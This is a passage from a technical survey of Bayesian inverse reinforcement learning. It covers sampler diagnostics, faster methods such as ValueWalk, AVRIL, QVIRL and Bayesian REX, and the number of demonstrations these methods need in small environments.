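In IRL, the choice of quantity to monitor matters because some combinations of rewards can settle long before others. After 10,000 visits in the left-or-right example, the posterior is a narrow ridge along which L and R each vary by about 1, but R − L varies by only about 0.02. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, so a step much larger than 0.02 changes R − L too much and is usually rejected. Moving along the whole ridge in steps of 0.02 takes about 2,500 moves of each reward, while R − L settles within a few moves.

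A user who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can therefore check R̂ for differences in Q\* or for the policy loss. Someone who wants the rewards or plans to use them in a new environment has to check each reward as well. Ridges like this also appear in less artificial problems. In the grid from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the goal state could have a negative reward, but only if the other states did too, since the expert might be going there to escape them.

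### Effective sample size and Monte Carlo error

A good R̂ does not mean that there are enough draws. If ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart, S draws have an effective sample size of

S / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …).

When the correlation between neighbouring steps is ρ and falls by the same factor at each further step, the effective sample size of S steps simplifies to S(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.99, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent draws. Keeping every 20th step leaves 500 draws, still equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Thinning the chain this way adds no information, but it saves storage, and it saves time if each kept draw is slow to process.

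Monte Carlo error is the error that comes from having a finite number of draws. For an average, its standard error is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. Take the policy "always go right", which met the PAC guarantee for ε = 9 and δ = 0.05 after a single "right" because its chance of losing more than 9 was 0.026. A user who has to estimate this probability from draws with an effective sample size of 50 gets a standard error of

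√(0.026 × 0.974 / 50) = 0.022.

An estimate of 0.026 could then easily come from a true value above 0.05. In about a quarter of such runs, no draw would show the large loss. For the limit of 0.05 to be two standard errors above the estimate, the effective sample size must be about 180. Reaching that size would take about 12 hours at the speed measured for PolicyWalk on a grid of 144 states.

The effective sample size differs from one quantity to another. A chain can estimate the average loss well but visit the rare, high-loss reward functions only a few times, in clusters. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* therefore proposes a local version of the effective sample size for quantiles and particular parts of the distribution. A user who needs a value at risk or a small failure probability should compute the effective sample size for that quantity.

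### Modes that the chains miss

None of these statistics can detect a region that no chain has visited. This matters in IRL because, as Ramachandran and Amir note, the posterior is typically multimodal, with separate peaks for different explanations of the behaviour.

A variant of the running example shows how peaks arise. The expert can walk away, which is worth 0, or enter a hall with two exits. As before, the left exit leads to an absorbing state with reward L and the right exit to one with reward R. The recording stops at the door of the hall, so the learner never sees which exit the expert takes. Suppose L and R are each 1 with prior probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

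After the expert has entered the hall 20 times, the candidate reward functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a posterior probability of almost 0.5. To move between them, PolicyWalk has to pass through (0, 0), which explains the behaviour badly, or (1, 1), which the prior makes improbable. It leaves either candidate about once in 2,000 steps and returns to the same one half the time, so it crosses to the other about once in 4,000 steps.

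A single chain of 500 steps will usually find one peak and look stable. Four chains that start at random and are too short to cross between peaks have a 1 in 8 chance of all ending up at the same one, in which case R̂ would not detect the problem. With ten chains, the chance falls to 1 in 512. Extra chains give much less protection if they all start from the same reward, such as one found by a quicker method.

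The chains may not have run long enough if they settle at different levels with little variation within each chain, if the estimates jump when a new chain is added, or if the results depend on the starting point, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis reported for PolicyWalk. It helps to start one chain from each plausible explanation of the behavior, such as a high reward at one of the possible goals.

If chains never cross between two peaks, the share of draws at each peak reflects where the chains started rather than the peak's posterior probability. Pooling the chains would then give a wrong answer, even if together they had found every peak. The user needs longer chains or a sampler that can jump between peaks.

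### Drawing from the prior and reweighting

Importance sampling avoids the random walk. The user draws reward functions independently from the prior and gives each a weight w equal to its likelihood p(D | r). Weighted averages of these draws estimate posterior averages, with no warm-up or step size. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is small when a few draws have most of the total weight.

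The method works well with the nine candidates of the left-or-right example and ten demonstrations of "right". On average, 100 draws from the prior are as useful as about 18 draws from the posterior. If the environment contains several separate junctions of this kind, each with its own L and R, a draw is useful only if it fits all of them, so the useful fractions for each junction multiply. With ten junctions, the useful share is 0.185^10, or about 5 in 100 million, and a billion draws from the prior are as useful as about 50 from the posterior.

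More data also makes the method less efficient, because the posterior occupies a smaller part of the prior. Let L and R vary uniformly between −1 and 1, and suppose the true value of R − L is 1. After 100 visits, about 20% of the draws count, and after 10,000 visits, about 2%. With ten junctions, the shares are about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10^17. In general, the share falls like m^(−k/2), where m is the number of visits to each junction and k is the number of reward combinations that the data determine.

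The computed effective sample size can also be misleading. If none of the draws lands where the posterior is concentrated, they may all fit about equally badly. Their weights are then similar, so the computed effective sample size is large even though the result is useless. The method is still a good check on an MCMC sampler in problems with two or three unknown rewards.

### Passive Langevin methods

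Vikram Krishnamurthy and colleagues have developed samplers with finite-sample bounds for a different version of IRL, in which an observer tries to reconstruct an agent's loss function J(θ) while the agent is still learning. The agent adjusts its parameters θ, for example those of its policy, by following noisy gradients to reduce J. The observer sees the successive values of θ and can work out each gradient from the change between them.

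Ordinary Langevin sampling moves a point α a small step downhill on J and then adds random noise. With suitable step and noise sizes, the long-run distribution of α has a density proportional to exp(−κJ(α)), where κ is a constant the user sets. The observer can't use this method directly because it doesn't choose the points θ where the agent evaluates its gradients. In 2021, Krishnamurthy and George Yin therefore proposed a passive version that weights each observed gradient by how close θ is to α. The user estimates the density of the sampled α values and recovers J as −(1/κ) log(density), up to a constant.

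Each draw here is a setting of the agent's parameters, not a candidate reward, and the method returns one estimate of J without a posterior. In the reinforcement learning example, J(θ) is the expected discounted cost of the policy with parameters θ, plus a penalty on large parameters. J therefore shows how good each policy is in that environment, but not which states or actions the costs come from. The data are steps of the agent's own training, so the method does not apply to recordings of an expert whose behaviour no longer changes.

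Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after a finite number of steps. They measure it by the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one distribution has to be moved to turn it into the other. The user picks a precision ρ, a step size h of at most (ρ / log(1/ρ))², and a number of steps k = κ·c·log(1/ρ)/h, where c measures how slowly the process forgets its start. With suitable settings for the weighting function and the starting distribution, the distance is then at most

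ρ · [C + √(10·c·n·log(1/ρ))],

where n is the number of parameters and C collects the other constants.

This takes about 1 million × κc steps with ρ = 0.01 and about 330 million × κc with ρ = 0.001. The bound on c grows exponentially with n. The weighting function must also become narrower as the dimension rises, so fewer of the observed gradients count. Snow and Krishnamurthy say they have not fully quantified this effect. They also assume that J has a bounded slope everywhere and that, on an unbounded domain, its slope grows with distance. No function can do both, so taken literally the theorem covers only bounded domains.

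The second theorem bounds the error in the cost reconstructed from T independent runs. Its constant grows like exp(κJ_max), where J_max is the highest cost in the region of interest, because the sampler rarely visits high-cost settings. As printed, the bound cannot become small, because a small failure probability requires the slack variable y to grow faster than T^1.5, which makes another term of the error grow with T. The term exp(−2y²/T³) looks like a slip, and the standard inequality for the share of runs that end inside the region should fix it.

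Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, covers only the limit of infinitely many steps and announces a chapter on finite samples. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026), in *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighting function by rewriting the gradient at a chosen point as a ratio of two ordinary averages over all the observed paths, whether or not any path passes through that point. The error of each average falls as one over the square root of the number of paths.

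They prove that the method converges in the limit and sketch a possible finite-sample analysis. Their test has one parameter and uses the cost function x⁴/4 + x²/2. With 5,000 paths, the estimated gradients were close to the true ones apart from a slight bias, and 2,000 steps of the outer chain reproduced the cost function closely. The test is easy because the observer sees the exact first and second derivatives of the cost function along each path. With one parameter, the observer could recover the cost function by integrating the first derivative, without sampling.

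## Reducing the computing cost

Because the softmax likelihood depends on Q\*, PolicyWalk has to solve a planning problem, or at least check whether an old solution still holds, for every proposed reward. This is quick in a grid of 100 states. In a video game, solving one planning problem can take hours or days, according to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), and even at an hour each, 10,000 steps would take more than a year.

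### Proposing Q-values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to Q\* is hard because the value of an action depends on the best choices in all later states. The opposite direction is easy. Rearranging the Bellman equation, which links Q\* to the reward and the value of the next state, gives

r(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ · E[max_b Q\*(s′, b)].

Given all the Q-values, computing each reward takes one average over next states and one subtraction. Every table of Q-values is optimal for exactly one reward function, so a sampler that moves through Q-values also moves through reward functions. ValueWalk, the sampler that *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2024, uses this fact and handles each proposal as follows.

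1. Propose a value Q(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Find the action with the highest Q in each state. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent takes these best actions.
3. Compute all the rewards at once as R = (I − γP)Q.
4. Compute the prior density of R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP.
5. Compute the likelihood by putting Q directly into the softmax formula.
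6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5, and use the product in the acceptance rule. If the walk accepts Q, record R as the draw.

In the left-or-right example with γ = 0.9, β = 1/9 and a separate reward for each action, the sampler might propose Q-values of −4.5 for going left, 7 for going right, −5 for staying on the left and 8 for staying on the right. The reward for staying on the right is then 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8, and the reward for going right is 7 − 0.9 × 8 = −0.2. The same calculation gives −0.5 for staying on the left and 0 for going left. The likelihood of one observed choice to go right is 1 / (1 + exp((−4.5 − 7)/9)) = 0.78. None of these calculations requires solving a planning problem, because the proposed Q-values already include the value of everything that follows.

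The determinant is the volume factor that Lazzati and Metelli had to correct for in their priors. It is 0.01 for every proposal in the left-or-right example, so it cancels there. It does not cancel in their stay-or-leave environment, where omitting it would give rewards that favour staying ten times too much weight relative to the rest and raise the prior probability that staying is optimal from 0.35 to 0.84.

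*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless reports that omitting the determinant made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the most probable rewards in a grid with a clear goal lead to similar policies. When each action has only one possible outcome, the determinant depends only on the loops in which the agent ends up, so policies that end at the same goal have the same determinant. A user cannot assume in advance that omitting the determinant is safe, and keeping it adds little computation, since the sampler needs to recompute it only when a best action changes.

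If rewards depend only on the state, the walk should run over state values instead of Q-values, so that the value space and the reward space have the same number of dimensions.

### Following the gradient

The posterior density is calculated from Q-values by arithmetic, so a program can work out the density's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. ValueWalk replaces the strict choice of the best action with a softmax to keep the function smooth. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient to make better proposals than random steps would.

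The algorithm treats the current sample like a ball on a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps and proposes the point where it ends up. This point can be far from the start and still be probable, because the path follows the shape of the landscape. The acceptance rule only has to correct the error from approximating a curved path with straight steps. ValueWalk uses a version called the no-U-turn sampler, which stops the path when it starts to double back.

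The table gives the computing time, in seconds, for the equivalent of one independent draw on gridworlds of three sizes.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, using the gradient makes PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and switching to Q-values speeds it up by a further factor of 24. Together, these changes would cut the time for the 180 effective draws required in the PAC example from 12 hours to a little over two minutes.

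ValueWalk takes almost the same time with 144 states as with 36, but this is unlikely to hold in larger environments. Multiplying a vector by a 144 × 144 matrix takes only about 20,000 multiplications, so fixed software overhead probably accounts for much of the 0.77 seconds. As the number of states grows, the matrix multiplication would eventually take up most of the time.

### ValueWalk in continuous environments

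When the state is continuous, such as the position and speed of a cart, a table cannot list a Q-value for every state. ValueWalk instead samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. It computes rewards and evaluates their prior only at a chosen list of state-action pairs.

If the program has a simulator, it can average over several possible next states. Otherwise, it uses the single recorded next state, which can be misleading if outcomes are random. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 4.5 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, its true reward is 0, but the reward calculated from a single recorded transition is either 4.5 or −4.5. The continuous version also omits the determinant, which has no direct equivalent when the number of network parameters differs from the number of rewards, so its samples would only approximate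 the posterior however long it ran.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this version on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The networks were tiny, with at most two layers of 24 units, but the runs still took 2 to 19 hours, mostly on a graphics processor. AVRIL, an approximate method described below, took 1 to 5 minutes.

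ValueWalk took longer than AVRIL, but its apprentice needed fewer demonstration trajectories to reach expert-level performance, although both methods came close to that level with 15. ValueWalk's predictions of the expert's actions on new trajectories also improved steadily with more data, whereas AVRIL's did so in only one of the three tasks.

### Updating fewer rewards

PolicyWalk proposes changing the reward of a state far from the demonstrations as often as that of a state the expert visited. Changing a distant state's reward hardly affects the likelihood, so the sampler nearly always accepts the change and the estimate drifts. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, make the sampler propose changes more often for states that more closely resemble the demonstrated ones. The user supplies the similarity function, such as exp(−d²/2σ²),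 where d is the distance between two states.

Their second modification is a cooling schedule, which raises the acceptance ratio to a power that starts at 25 and grows during the run. This draws the walk towards the peaks of the posterior.

Both changes were tested in an environment with 225 states in five rooms, using 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The test counted how many of the 5,000 demonstrated actions disagreed with the learned policy. The original sampler took about 600 steps to level off at roughly 500 disagreements. Cooling alone made it about three times as fast. Both changes together made it about ten times as fast and left about half as many disagreements. Since the expert acted at random 5% of the time, around 190 disagreements would remain even under the true reward.

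Both changes make the draws less useful as a measure of uncertainty. Choosing some states more often than others does not in itself alter the posterior, because a move and its reverse are still equally likely to be proposed. But one of the two settings used σ = 0.1. If distances are in grid cells, a state one cell from a demonstrated state then has a similarity to it of about 2 × 10^−22. States that the expert never visited effectively keep their starting rewards, so the draws show no uncertainty about the states for which the data are least informative. With σ = 1, the similarity at one cell is 0.61, and the problem affects only more distant states.

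Cooling has a stronger effect. After ten demonstrations in the left-or-right example, (−1, 1) is 6.4 times as probable as (0, 1). Cooling with a power of 25 raises this ratio to about 10^20, so the walk would almost never visit (0, 1).

### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

Another option is to use a likelihood that does not contain Q\*. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate this likelihood from training tasks with recorded expert behaviour and rewards. They have in mind applications such as medicine, where clinical notes may state the aims of past treatments and few demonstrations exist for a new clinician.

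Their method is kernel density estimation. To find the probability of a state-action pair under a candidate reward, it looks up how often similar pairs occur in the training data, and gives more weight to tasks whose rewards resemble the candidate:

p(s, a | r) ≈ Σ_j K(s, a; s_j, a_j) · K′(r, r_j) / Σ_j K′(r, r_j).

Here j indexes the training records, and K and K′ are functions that decrease with distance. Users who lack such records can create them by planning for a set of invented rewards before the random walk begins. The computation this planning requires does not grow with the number of draws.

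The estimate is a weighted average, so it cannot fall outside the range of the training data. Suppose that in the left-or-right example one training expert has the reward (0, 1) and goes right 73.1% of the time, and another has (1, 0) and goes right 26.9% of the time. An expert with (−1, 1) would go right 88.1% of the time, but no choice of K′ can bring the estimate above 73.1%. Mandyam and colleagues prove that their posterior concentrates on the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour as both data sets grow, provided that the training rewards cover the whole range of candidates. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

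Covering the range of possible reward functions becomes impractical as the number of rewards increases. Three reward levels in each of 25 states make 847 billion combinations. In a 5 × 5 grid with three training tasks, the average reward correctly identified the goal but was wrong in some other states. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues therefore describe rewards by a few features. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 state-action pairs from the new task, their policies had a lower loss than AVRIL's in all four settings. The comparison mainly shows the value of the extra data from the training tasks, which AVRIL could use only through the mean and variance of its prior.

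### Learning from ranked trajectories

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, relies on a different kind of data. The user provides trajectories and a list of pairs in which one trajectory is better than the other. The likelihood that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

exp(β R(τ_j)) / [exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j))],

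where R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory. With β = 1, a trajectory that earns 1 more than another ranks above it with a probability of 0.73. The formula does not involve the actions that the agent could have taken instead, so it needs neither planning nor a model of the environment. The rankings can come from a person, or from recordings of a learner that improves over time, with later attempts ranked higher.

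For video games, the method first trains a neural network to turn each screen into a short list of features, then freezes the network. The sampler draws only the weights w that combine these features into a reward. The program sums the features along each trajectory once, before sampling, so a trajectory's total reward is the dot product of w and this sum. With 10 trajectories and 50 features, computing the total rewards for a new w takes 500 multiplications, however long the trajectories are. The sampler can therefore produce 100,000 draws in five minutes on a laptop, although the draws are correlated and so are equivalent to fewer independent draws.

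*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier account of the method, reports that it was competitive with the best imitation methods of the time on five Atari games. Poor demonstrations do no harm if they are ranked correctly. The main limitation is that all the draws share one set of frozen features. If the network has discarded a detail that matters to the expert, every draw ignores it, and the spread of the draws does not reveal the omission.

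### The single most probable reward

Someone who needs only one reward function can search for the maximum of the posterior instead of sampling from it. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), prove that Q\* has a gradient for almost every reward function. Their program repeatedly shifts the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. It may still have to solve a planning problem after a shift, but it needs far fewer shifts than a random walk needs steps. It also stores each optimal policy with the region of rewards for which that policy is optimal, and reuses the policy when a later reward function falls in the same region, which made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. If the posterior has several local maxima, the search can stop at one that isn't the highest.

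Choi and Kim also show that three older methods each return the most probable reward under a particular prior and likelihood: maximum entropy IRL, a form of maximum margin planning, and one of Ng and Russell's algorithms.

Choi and Kim (2011) argue that the peak of the posterior takes less computation to find than the mean and is also a better estimate of the reward function. In their example, five states form a chain with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. A policy planned with the posterior mean keeps the agent at the left end, whereas one planned with the peak agrees with the expert.

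The choice of prior partly explains this result. The two priors are normal distributions centred on the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, but the rewards must lie between 0 and 1. This restriction shifts the prior means to 0.47 and 0.54, away from the true rewards, but leaves the peaks there. With a uniform prior, however, the posterior mean still gave the wrong policy and the posterior peak gave the right one.

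In larger tests, on grids of 576 and 1,024 states, the results depended on the prior. When the prior matched the distribution of the true rewards, the peak led to a smaller policy loss than the sampler's mean in all four settings where both have results. With a uniform prior, the peak was further than the mean from the true weights in all four settings, and in one of them its policy loss was 1.63, compared with 0.35 for the mean. Only the gradient method has results for the two largest problems, which have 576 and 1,024 reward weights.

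### AVRIL and the width of its posterior

Variational inference returns a distribution over rewards but restricts its shape. The user chooses a family of simple distributions, often Gaussians, and an optimiser finds the member q that is closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising

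E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)).

The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

The first term still depends on Q\*, so this alone does not remove the planning. Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2021, avoids it by training two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other outputs a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step the objective adds

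log π(a|s) − KL(q ‖ p) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)),

where π is the softmax policy for the Q-values. The quantity Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′) is the reward that the Q-values imply, so the last term ties the two networks together with a strength λ that the user chooses. Training requires only the demonstrations, without a simulator or a model of the environment.

Using one set of Q-values makes the method fast but distorts the uncertainty, because the user's choice of λ determines the width of the posterior, when the data should. The demonstrations influence q only through the implied reward, which is a single number for each step. If this number equals the prior mean, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives q a variance of (1 − λ) times the prior variance, regardless of the number of visits to the state. For λ of 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero.

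In tests by Bajgar and colleagues on a nine-state grid, the method was sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.1 the result was practically the prior, and with λ = 0.5 the spread almost vanished in every state. With λ = 0.2, five states had standard deviations below 0.2, whereas exact sampling gave between 40 and 64. The spread collapsed well before λ reached 1, possibly because this version of AVRIL applies the constraint to all five actions in each state.

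### QVIRL

Bajgar and colleagues published Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL) in August 2026. It is also a variational method, but like ValueWalk it computes rewards from Q-values. It keeps a distribution over the Q-values. Each round of training has four steps.

1. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for Q\*, plus a short list of numbers called an embedding. Q-values with similar embeddings are strongly correlated. Together these outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution.
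2. The Bellman equation turns this into a distribution over rewards.
3. An approximate formula gives the probability of each demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values.
4. The optimiser adjusts the network to raise the log-probability of the demonstrations and lower the KL divergence between the reward distribution and the prior.

The correlations matter because behaviour depends on differences between Q-values. If the Q-values of "left" and "right" each have a standard deviation of 5 and their correlation is 0.98, their difference has a standard deviation of only 1. It can then be clear which action is better even though the value of each is uncertain.

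Step 2 contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. If two independent Q-values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger one has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. A shortcut is to use the Q-value distribution of the action with the highest mean. In this example, the shortcut puts the next state's value at 0 and overestimates the current reward by 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.51. Bajgar and colleagues still recommend starting with the shortcut when coding the method, because it worked well in most cases.

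Step 3 can leave the distribution over Q-values too broad when an expert makes noisy choices in the same state many times. The objective averages the probability of an action over the Q-values before taking the logarithm, so a broad distribution with the right average fits the data as well as a narrow one. Suppose the expert in the left-or-right example goes right 73.1% of the time, and R − L has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact posterior narrows to R − L = 1 as visits accumulate. Under the printed objective, the standard deviation of R − L levels off at about 0.88 even with unlimited data. The usual variational objective averages the logarithms and does not have this problem.

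#### The test on 100 gridworlds

The main test of QVIRL's posterior used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 draws from ValueWalk as the reference and chose AVRIL's λ to suit the test as well as possible. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
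| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the policy planned with the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL is clearly overconfident, but the first two rows are weaker evidence for QVIRL than they seem, because the true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the methods used as their prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have 90% of the true rewards inside its intervals, with an average log density of about −2.52. With at most 25 recorded steps in 64 states, even the exact posterior raises the average log density by less than 0.1.

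The return is better evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations, and QVIRL's return is close to that of exact sampling. But its predicted policy is only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's is. The test also could not reveal the problem with repeated noisy choices, because most states had one visit or none.

#### Results on Atari

QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, using 20 expert trajectories for each game. Bayesian REX had learned from game screens in 2020, but it used rankings and frozen features, whereas QVIRL trains its whole network on the demonstrations. The methods compared with QVIRL include behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the expert's actions, and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that estimates a single set of Q-values.

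| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood of expert actions, Pong | Log-likelihood, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.8 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1 | −5.2 |

QVIRL's scores are within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's. Pong is of little use for comparing the better methods, because plain copying scores 19.1 out of a possible 21.

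The log-likelihoods are for expert actions on trajectories not used in training. QVIRL scores highest, but this does not show that its probabilities are accurate. If the scores are averages per action, as in the other experiments, assigning equal probability to the six actions in each game would score −1.8, better than all four methods. No exact posterior is available for comparison at this scale. In continuous environments and games, the user must also choose a weight for QVIRL's KL term, so the width of its posterior again depends partly on a setting.

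### Language models

Researchers have also applied variational methods to language models, where a state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on AVRIL and treats the reward as a hidden variable behind the demonstrated text. It points out that AVRIL's joint training is difficult because the reward keeps changing while the Q-network learns, whereas reinforcement learning normally fits Q-values to a fixed reward.

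Text generation makes one part of the calculation easier because adding a token to a text always gives the same new text, so one recorded step is enough to know the next state exactly. Model size remains an obstacle to sampling, since ValueWalk needed hours for networks with a few dozen units. Sampling only the weights of a last layer, as Bayesian REX does, is more practical. Developers also commonly use Bayesian REX's ranking formula to train reward models on human comparisons, though they usually fit a single reward.

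### When exact sampling is worth its price

In a small environment with known dynamics, there is little reason to use an approximation instead of sampling. AVRIL took 43 seconds to converge on the grid with nine states, and ValueWalk produces about 215 effective draws in that time. With 144 states, ValueWalk takes about 13 minutes to produce a thousand effective draws.

In larger environments, the choice of method depends on what the user wants from the posterior. A guarantee about rare, large losses depends on the tails of the distribution, where a Gaussian can be badly wrong. On the nine-state grid, the exact posterior for the dangerous square was strongly skewed, and the rewards of some squares were so closely linked that treating them as independent would be a mistake. Hours of sampling are reasonable when a decision depends on such details. They are harder to justify when the user has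 plenty of demonstrations and only wants an apprentice for the same environment, since methods that need less computation performed about as well in the control tasks with 15 trajectories. Where people can rank trajectories, Bayesian REX can sample with little computation even in large environments.

The total computing time also depends on how often the calculation has to run. ValueWalk runs for hours once, during learning, and its apprentice then chooses each action in less than a millisecond. A learner that asks the expert for one demonstration at a time has to compute a new posterior after each one. At two hours per posterior, 30 demonstrations would take 60 hours of computing, during which the expert would have to wait.

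If a problem is too large for an exact sampler, the sampler can still be run on a smaller version to check an approximate method. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends this, for example to find out which family of distributions suits the problem before relying on a variational method. The smaller version should have about as many visits per state as the real data, and an expert who is about as noisy. Otherwise the check can miss an error that appears only when the expert faces the same choice many times.

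## How many demonstrations and transitions are needed in small environments

A faster sampler reduces computing time, but narrowing the posterior requires more data. Researchers have worked out how much data IRL needs mainly for small environments, whose states and actions fit in a table. Most of their bounds give the number of transitions a learner must observe if it starts without knowing the dynamics. Others give the number of expert trajectories needed when the dynamics are known.

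The number of demonstrations and transitions needed also depends on what the learner has to find. If a strictly optimal expert in the left-or-right example goes right, one demonstration is enough for a good policy in the same environment, because the learner can copy it. To find one reward function under which "right" is optimal, the learner also has to know roughly where each action leads. To find the whole feasible set, it has to know this precisely, because errors in its estimate of the dynamics move the boundary of the set.

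From here on, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

### One reward that reproduces the expert's policy

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that knows the expert's policy, which assigns one action to each state, but has to estimate the dynamics from samples. Rewards depend only on the state. The learner succeeds if its reward function makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics.

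Their bound requires a separation condition: for some reward function whose absolute values add up to 1, the expert's action in every state must have a Q-value at least γΔ higher than any other action's, where Δ is a positive margin. (They write this margin as β, which is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) Without a margin, even the best reward leaves the expert's action tied with another in at least one state. The slightest error in the estimated dynamics can then make the expert look suboptimal under every reward except zero, and no finite number of samples rules this out.

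The algorithm looks for the smallest reward function, measured by the sum of its absolute values, under which the expert's action wins by a fixed amount in every state according to the estimated dynamics. Keeping the rewards small limits the damage from estimation errors, because an error in a transition probability shifts the Q-values more when the rewards are large. The result is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

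64/(αΔ²) · [((S − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4SA/δ),

where every state must be reachable from the start in one step with a probability of at least α.

The bound grows at least like S³ log(SA), because the probabilities of reaching S different states in one step cannot all exceed 1/S, so 1/α is at least S. This is faster than the S² log(SA)/Δ² growth that Komanduru and Honorio give in their summary.

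Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a lower bound on the number of samples needed. They construct S nearly identical problems, each with a reward that fits only that problem. Picking the right problem takes about log S units of information, and each observed step supplies only about 1/S of a unit. By Fano's inequality, a learner that sees fewer than on the order of S log S steps therefore picks the wrong problem at least half the time.

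This lower bound is weak. With 100 states, its formula gives 47 steps, which is less than one visit per state. It is also far below the upper bound, which grows like S⁶ log(SA) for the problems in the proof because their margin is only about 0.7/S^1.5.

The same paper tests five methods, including Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior, on problems with seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032. For these values, a version of the lower bound that includes the margin gives about 370 steps, while the upper bound gives 1.4 billion samples (with α = 1/7 and δ = 0.05). When the amount of data was near or below the lower bound, every method reproduced the expert's policy in fewer than half of the trials. The methods improved only with much more data, so the lower bound does not indicate how much data a user should collect.

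### From one reward to the whole feasible set

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) has the more ambitious goal of inferring rewards for use in a second environment, whose dynamics and discount factor γ′ the learner knows. The learner may query a simulator at any state and action, and each query returns a next state and the expert's action. The paper derives its bound by tracking an error through four steps.

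1. The expert is deterministic, so one query in each state reveals its whole policy. All remaining error comes from the dynamics.
2. For every reward that truly fits, some reward that fits under the estimated dynamics differs from it at each state and action by at most γ times the error in the expected value of the next state.
3. State values are at most Rmax/(1 − γ) in size. With n queries of a state-action pair, the reward error is therefore of order γRmax/((1 − γ)√n).
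4. A reward error of e changes Q\* in the second environment by at most e/(1 − γ′).

Requiring a final error of at most ε and adding up the queries for all SA pairs gives a total of order

γ²Rmax² SA / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²).

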